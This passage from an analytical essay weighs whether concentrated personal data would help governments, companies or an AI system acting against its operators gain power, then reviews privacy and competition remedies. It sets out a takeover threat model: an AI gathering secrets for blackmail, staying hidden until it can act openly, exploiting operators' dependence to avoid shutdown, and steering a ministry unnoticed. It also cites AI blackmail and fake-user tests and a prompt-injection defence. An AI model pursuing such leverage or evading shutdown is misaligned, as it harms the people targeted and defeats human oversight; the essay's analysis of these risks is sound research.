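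Concentrated data makes little difference to a weak system, which fails either way, or to an overwhelming one, which succeeds either way. Even doubling the weak system's chance of success changes very little, because that chance is so small. The objection that a superintelligence would not need anyone's personal data therefore applies well to Bostrom's final stages but poorly to the earlier ones. Whether data concentration matters depends partly on how long AI systems spend in the middle row. If they pass through it in a few weeks, concentration may hardly matter.

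Even in the middle row, the data may be less useful than expected, since personal facts have added little to AI persuasion and predictions of people's lives have been poor. But private messages could reveal an official's secrets, which would be more useful to a system than predictions for gaining leverage over that official.

AI also makes large stores of data more useful. Schneier (2026) points out that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI is about to remove this limit because it can summarise conversations and sort millions of them by topic. Suppose an agency has recorded a million hour-long phone calls. An employee who listens for 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to hear them all. If software could process them in a week, the agency could use a previously almost worthless archive to find out who is complaining about whom.

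This applies to anyone who can run the software, which is why most of the evidence that records bring power comes from governments and criminals. Governments have used records to find opponents, and an extortionist used Claude to choose which stolen files would do the most damage. These cases are a fair analogy for how an AI system acting alone might find secrets, but a weak one for how it might exploit them, because it may lack a government's police or an extortionist's means of receiving money.

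### Does it matter who holds the data?

The premise about concentration has the least evidence of any of the premises. No study compares how much power an AI system could gain from concentrated records with how much it could gain from the same records spread among many holders. Some arithmetic can still show what the answer depends on.

Suppose a system wants three kinds of record about a minister (messages, movements and debts) and has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one company. If it needs all three kinds, its chances are:

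one company holds everything: 10%

three separate companies, each with its own defences: 0.1³ = 0.1%

Concentration makes this attack a hundred times more likely to succeed. Now suppose that any one of the three would do, because the minister has an embarrassing secret and each kind of record would reveal it:

one company holds everything: 10%

three separate companies: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Here concentration protects the minister. Blackmail is usually like the second case, since one secret is enough. Working out who in a government is loyal, who is wavering and who talks to whom is more like the first. Concentration would therefore be more useful to a system with large political ambitions than to one trying to frighten a single engineer, provided the larger company is no harder to break into.

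A hostile AI system may well find it harder to steal data from one central store than from many small ones. A central store can have a good security team, a log of every search and a way to cut off intruders. Among ten thousand small stores, some will have gone unchecked for years. Defenders also notice one enormous theft more easily than thousands of small ones. This is a strong objection to the view that concentration simply helps a hostile AI system.

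An off switch works only if somebody is willing to use it, and people are less willing to shut down something they depend on. If an AI system got into a cloud provider that hosts hospitals, shutting down the affected servers would cut the hospitals off from patients' records. Normally the provider could stop the AI model and leave the servers running. But if its engineers had come to rely on the same model to repair faults and balance traffic, they might hesitate to stop it, which would give the system more time without it having to threaten anyone. Dependence of this kind is probably the most plausible way for concentration to help an AI system, and it has very little to do with personal data.

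### Would people stop it in time?

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to the story of a frog that stays in slowly warming water until it boils to death. Real frogs climb out, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would too. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide into disaster without serious resistance, and for including only feedback that makes the danger worse.

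Jedlička's historical examples are mixed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived, and both kinds of machine spread anyway. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. People reliably object to a technology that threatens their livelihood, but they may not object early enough or to the right thing.

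He is also a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. She does describe citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more of it. Resistance has backfired in this way in several dictatorships.

Jedlička's account suggests a further difficulty, because he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and businesses depend on AI and who would defend it against its opponents. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when users' protests made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o. The model did not have to organise the protests, but it stayed available for only about six months afterwards.

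How people respond also depends on what they can see. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, readers considered a trading system that gathers a large share of the world's wealth. One thought this would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. That seems right if everyone knows there is a single trader. A system that bought through ten thousand companies might escape notice for longer.

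The same distinction applies to leverage, because a hospital notices at once if someone cuts off its email but may never notice if someone reads it. In AISI's test, it also took far longer to detect what Mythos 5 was doing than to stop it.

Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ. Countries would therefore not all face the danger at once, and a disaster in one might warn the others. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which the whole world fails in the same way. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that rival states may cut corners on safety, and a government that thinks it is in a race may treat a rival's accident as a chance to get ahead.

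There is evidence that people sometimes respond too slowly to prevent harm, but none that they would keep failing to respond until an AI system's power was permanent. We could hardly expect such evidence before it happened.

### Money, force and legitimacy

An AI system that knows a great deal about people may still be unable to make them obey. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They think people can limit a system's power even as its capability grows, using ordinary tools such as restricted permissions, monitoring and laws about who may control what. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

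So far, AI systems have been more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers, which is some evidence against doubts about AI persuasion. But those results involved only very small requests, and nobody has shown that an AI system can persuade an official to commit treason.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, made another argument against the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity turned apes into the dominant species. Davis replied that the much larger earlier increase had brought no comparable power. He suggested that a superintelligent system might be to people what a man is to a mouse, or it might be more like an elephant, which has a much bigger brain than a mouse but has not wiped mice out.

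A common reply is that an AI system could get what it lacks from others. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the example of Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by allying with its discontented subjects, timing his actions carefully and using terror. The essay argues that modest advantages in information and coordination let a tiny group redirect a civilisation, and that a superintelligence would have far larger advantages.

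Cortés is a fair example of borrowed force, since most of the men who fought on his side were local. But they had armies and grievances of their own before he arrived. He was also helped by a smallpox epidemic that killed a great many of his opponents, which had nothing to do with information. He did need to know which peoples hated paying tribute to the Aztecs, but an AI system could learn about similar grievances today from public sources such as newspapers.

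The essay's other example, the colonisation of Australia, has a similar problem. Settlers overwhelmed the Aboriginal population with weapons, disease and numbers, and then ignored its wishes. A conflict with a much more capable AI system may well end the same way, but we can't infer much from this example about whether databases would help the system win.

An AI system could also get money by stealing or earning it, and it could hire people who never learn who is paying them. Legitimacy would be harder to get. Police officers obey a minister because they accept that ministers may give orders, and most would not accept orders from a chatbot. The system would therefore do better to advise a minister than to give orders itself.

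### Why companies and governments are the likelier route

Companies and governments already have much of what an AI system would have to borrow, and they have used it.

| | Government | Company | AI system acting against its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of making people comply | Police, prisons, permits | Money, lawyers, control of a service | Whatever it can steal, buy or talk people into |
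| Need for secrecy | Low where the law allows it or nobody dares object | Moderate | High, because operators can switch it off |
| Strongest cases so far | Detentions in Xinjiang, Iran's removal from SWIFT | Facebook's restrictions on Australian news | Blackmail of a fictional executive, fake users in AISI's test |

The case is strongest for governments. They can demand records from every company in the country, and they do not have to hide this if the law permits it. When the aims belong to officials, the premise about conflicting aims does not require a theory of machine motivation, because many governments have wanted things their people did not. It is unclear how long such power lasts, since East Germany and China in 2022 show that surveillance does not always stop people from protesting.

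Companies' leverage comes mainly from services that people and governments would struggle to replace, and personal data help chiefly by keeping those services profitable. A company that pushes too hard faces regulators and angry customers. Companies can also extend the state's reach. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention Amazon's Ring, which had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments, and note that private ownership can legitimise surveillance that the law would not let the state carry out itself.

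The case that data concentration would help an actor gain power is weakest, at present, for an AI system acting against its operators. It requires all five premises to hold, and the system would have to stay hidden until it had the means to act openly. That could change quickly if AI systems become much more capable. Even if this outcome is less likely than the others, it could be worse, because a system that can copy itself may not die as dictators do or go bankrupt as companies do.

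The three actors may also become hard to tell apart. Suppose an interior ministry uses an AI system to decide whom the police should investigate. It gives the system tax files, phone records and camera footage, and after a year of good results officials stop checking most of its recommendations. If the system had aims of its own, it would already have the ministry's data, and the police would act on its advice as part of their job. It would not need to break into anything or persuade anyone. Unless someone looked closely, the system's use of power would be indistinguishable from the ministry's. The concentration that made the ministry strong would also have spared the system most of the effort of gaining that power.

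## Which measures reduce the leverage, and what do they cost?

Most proposals for limiting leverage try to reduce the amount of data, restrict who can access it, or make services easier to leave. Data that doesn't exist can't be misused, and a provider has little leverage over customers who can easily leave. These three aims can conflict. The hardest case is a court order requiring Google to share search data with its competitors, which may reduce Google's market power but gives more companies copies of people's searches.

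### Collecting and keeping less

The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, is stricter than most American ones. A company may collect only what it reasonably needs to provide the product a customer asked for, and it may not sell sensitive data at all. Under such a rule, a weather app could use a phone's location for a forecast but could not sell the location data.

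California lets residents remove records that data brokers already hold. Since January 2026, they have been able to send all registered brokers a single deletion request through a state website called DROP, and brokers have had to process those requests since August (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026). The site scrambles each person's details before brokers download them (CalPrivacy, *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?*, 2026). Brokers look for matches in their own files and have 45 days to delete what they find. They must also delete anything they later acquire about the person (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026). Otherwise, a broker could buy the same file again.

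Data brokers that are late to delete records under California's one-stop deletion system face fines of $200 per request per day, according to HeySoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker*. More than 300,000 people, still fewer than 1 per cent of Californians, had signed up by June 2026, so a broker that ignored them all could owe $60 million for each day of delay. A broker that identifies a phone only by its advertising identifier will not be able to match it to an email address. The system also does not cover records that Google and Meta collect from their own users. Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* counts four states that regulate brokers, and only California offers one-stop deletion. Brokers have been processing requests for only four months, which is too short to judge how much data will be deleted.

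A federal rule in force since April 2025 is meant to keep large datasets about Americans out of China, Russia and a few other countries. For example, it bans brokers from selling them precise locations from more than 1,000 devices, or health data on more than 10,000 people, even with the names removed. A broker selling to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to them. It is hard to tell how well this works, because a buyer that breaks its promise would probably do so quietly. The rule also does not limit what American companies and agencies can buy from one another.

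Fines can make selling data less profitable if companies have to pay them. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million over the sale of customers' locations. AT&T and Verizon argued that the fines violated their right to a jury trial. The Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 in June 2026, but its reasoning makes future fines easier to resist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the fines are constitutional because they are not binding. A company can refuse to pay until the Justice Department sues it and wins before a jury, and it owes no interest in the meantime.

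These carriers had already paid their fines under protest, though the fines were small for companies of their size. AT&T's $57 million is about four hours of its revenue. *Location data stories* (Bode, Cushing and Masnick) also points out that the fines came six years after newspapers first exposed the abuse.

### Making records harder to reach

A warrant rule for bought data would let brokers keep the records but require an agency to persuade a judge before getting them. The House of Representatives passed a bill with such a rule in April 2024, but it died in the Senate. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own officials in 2025. Such rules slow investigations, although the firearms bureau's arson case suggests that agents can sometimes manage without bought data. They also don't restrict companies or criminals who buy the same records.

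Encryption and processing on the device protect against a wider range of actors, because the company has no readable copy to sell, surrender or lose. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can decrypt a conversation. Someone who breaks into the company's servers can't read the messages, but can often see who contacted whom and when.

Google's location history shows both the benefit and the drawback of moving data onto users' devices. American police used "geofence" warrants to ask Google to identify every phone near a crime scene, and the company received about 11,500 of these warrants in 2020. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move the history from its servers to users' phones, and it can no longer search everyone's movements in this way. The change put an enormous store of records out of the reach of thieves and governments, but police lost a tool that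 had helped them solve robberies and murders.

Governments sometimes resist such changes. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

Encryption also doesn't protect messages from an AI assistant that the user has allowed to read them. Narrow permissions can help. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues split an assistant into two models. One plans the work using only the user's request. The other reads emails and documents but cannot send anything or use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information came from before sending it out. An email with hidden instructions therefore cannot make the assistant forward the whole mailbox.

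The protected assistant completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one. That reduction seems acceptable for an assistant that handles a person's bank statements. The design protects mainly against outsiders. If the planning model had aims of its own, the checks would limit what it could send, but it would still write the plans.

### Making services easier to leave

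Portability lets people take their data with them when they leave a service. Interoperability lets people on different services communicate, so they can leave one without losing touch with everyone on it. Portability would be little help to the students who felt trapped on TikTok because their friends were there, since it would only give them a file of their own old videos.

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to support data portability and interoperability, and has banned them from combining a person's data from different services without consent. The interoperability rules cover messaging apps but not social networks. WhatsApp opened to other messaging apps in Europe in November 2025, but the first two to connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, were tiny. Signal had already declined because it thought connecting would weaken its users' privacy. Interoperability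 can reduce privacy because a message between two services passes through both.

The evidence from telephones is better. Minjung Park (2011) found that American mobile prices fell, mainly for people who made a lot of calls, after customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they changed network. Portability can therefore work, but keeping a number is much simpler than moving a hospital's software, so we can infer little from this about how much it would help cloud customers.

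The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice. From January 2027, providers may not charge them for switching. The effect may be modest, because rewriting software for a new provider usually costs far more than the switching fees.

An institution can also use several providers at once. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had backups with another company, which helped it recover, although members could not see their accounts for about a week. A second provider costs money and takes staff time, and the backup is another copy of the data that somebody could steal.

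### Giving Google's data to its rivals

Judge Mehta ordered Google to share data so that it would lose part of the advantage it had gained from its exclusive deals (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what Google must provide and caps the price at the cost of supplying it.

Part of the data describes web pages. For every page in its search index, Google must supply the address, the times it first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a few other details. This data could save a new search engine a lot of work, and it doesn't include who searched for what.

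The other part is the user data behind two of Google's ranking models, Glue and RankEmbed. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the judge's description of the Glue data, which link searches and results to what users did next, such as clicking or hovering over a result. Google must release the user data at least twice, and the court will decide exactly how often. Google does not have to share its algorithms or its advertising data.

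Only a "qualified competitor" can receive any of this. It must meet security standards, accept regular audits, have a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. It must prove every year that it still qualifies. AI companies are eligible, and Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble renewing their status. Some likely recipients therefore already hold a great deal of personal data.

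The federal and state governments that sued Google will choose the privacy protections, with advice from a committee of five technical experts. Google then has up to six months to put them in place. A licence will bar recipients from selling or sharing the data without permission and limit its use to search engines, search ads and AI products that answer questions. Mehta acknowledged that even with safeguards, the user data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals.

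Every recipient is another place from which the data could leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google has a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, and five competitors have a 3 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks rises from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent:

1 − (0.99 × 0.97⁵) ≈ 0.15

Sharing only searches that many people have made helps protect privacy, but it leaves out the rare searches that small search engines need help with. They already handle popular searches well, as Klein and colleagues found with Cliqz. Rare searches are also the most likely to identify someone, because few people look up a particular street, surname and illness. The searches that would help a competitor most are therefore often the most dangerous to share.

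The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data, but Google chose to include only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that this left out about 99 per cent of searches. DuckDuckGo has a reason to complain because it wants the data, but such a threshold would certainly remove most rare searches. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply.

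The American order also makes Google supply competitors with ready-made search results and ads for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its American searches. The limit then falls so that the competitor has to build its own results. This shares fewer old records, but it sends new ones to Google, because Google has to see a search to answer it. The judgment tightly limits what Google may keep from requests for results, but Google may use competitors' data from requests for ads to improve its own advertising systems.

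In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google argues that sharing would endanger Americans' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but Judge Mehta shares the first worry, and the falling limit addresses the second. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that supports stronger remedies, thinks instead that Mehta cut down the governments' proposals so much that the sharing may achieve little.

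Little had happened by late 2026. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal because data sharing was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is lined up to receive data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). In August the two sides were still negotiating the terms on which the expert committee could hire staff (Department of Justice filing, 2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since accused the governments of demanding more than the judge intended. The appeals court could hear arguments as early as 9 December, and it may uphold the order, change it or throw it out.

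The order's benefit looks small if Microsoft is the main recipient, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would leave Bing's market share unchanged. The benefit could be much larger for a new search engine or an AI company that has few searches to learn from. Either way, Google would keep all its records, so the order could weaken its market power without reducing the information it has about people.

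Banning Google from paying to be the default search engine would not require anyone to copy users' searches. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the default mattered far more than data. The states are asking the appeals court for such a ban, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Mehta rejected one because it would harm the companies Google pays. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from Google's payments. Apple might also keep Google as its default without being paid, in which case the ban would save Google billions of dollars and change very little.

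### Do privacy rules favour the largest companies?

Privacy rules can reduce data collection but increase concentration. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside companies for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and many of these companies collect data on visitors. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of them for European visitors. Websites tended to drop the smaller companies, and concentration among these suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of that increase came from Google and Facebook gaining share.

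Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the rise in concentration lasted among advertising companies. The study is good evidence that a privacy law can help the largest firms, but weak evidence that the benefit must be permanent. It also measured how many websites used each supplier, not how much data each supplier held.

Apple's limits on tracking raise a similar problem, because Apple sells advertising itself. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues (2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple began requiring permission for tracking in 2021. The apps contained about as much tracking code as before, and nine of them used a workaround to recognise the same phone across apps. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected that Apple had made the permission process needlessly complicated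 for other companies' apps.

Still, the limits seem to have helped people. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), by Bo Bian and colleagues, found that complaints about financial fraud fell more in American neighbourhoods with more iPhone users. Those neighbourhoods may differ in other ways, but this is one of the few studies to link less tracking to less harm.

### The case against restriction

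Small firms often depend on data that large ones collect. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, tested the effect of barring the company from using data from other websites and apps to choose who saw an ad. For the median advertiser, the cost of winning a customer rose from about $44 to $60, and small advertisers seemed to suffer most. A large retailer with records on millions of customers can manage without Meta's data more easily than a new shop can.

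Rules can also stop products from appearing. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The missing new apps are a more serious loss, because nobody can tell in advance which would have become popular.

Limiting how long police keep records may hinder their work less than limiting collection. New Hampshire makes police delete number-plate scans within three minutes unless the plate matches an alert. Officers can still stop a stolen car as it passes a camera, but they cannot check a week later who drove past a murder scene. A one-week limit, which Flock now recommends, would preserve most of their ability to search past records.

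Restrictions on data may do the most harm to medical research. After the GDPR took effect, a Finnish health institute stopped sending data to American scientists with whom it had long studied diabetes, because the two sides could not agree on legal terms. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2009) found that state privacy laws had reduced American hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about 24 per cent. They later linked electronic records to fewer deaths among newborn babies, which suggests that restricting data can lead to deaths. Nearly all American hospitals now have such records, so this particular harm has mostly passed.

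Researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by running their analysis where the data is stored. In 2020 a British project called OpenSAFELY used the records of 17 million adults in England to study which patients were most likely to die of covid. The records stayed with the company that already stored them for family doctors. Researchers submitted code and received tables of results, without downloading anyone's file. This greatly limits what a dishonest researcher could steal, but a single company still holds all 17 million records.
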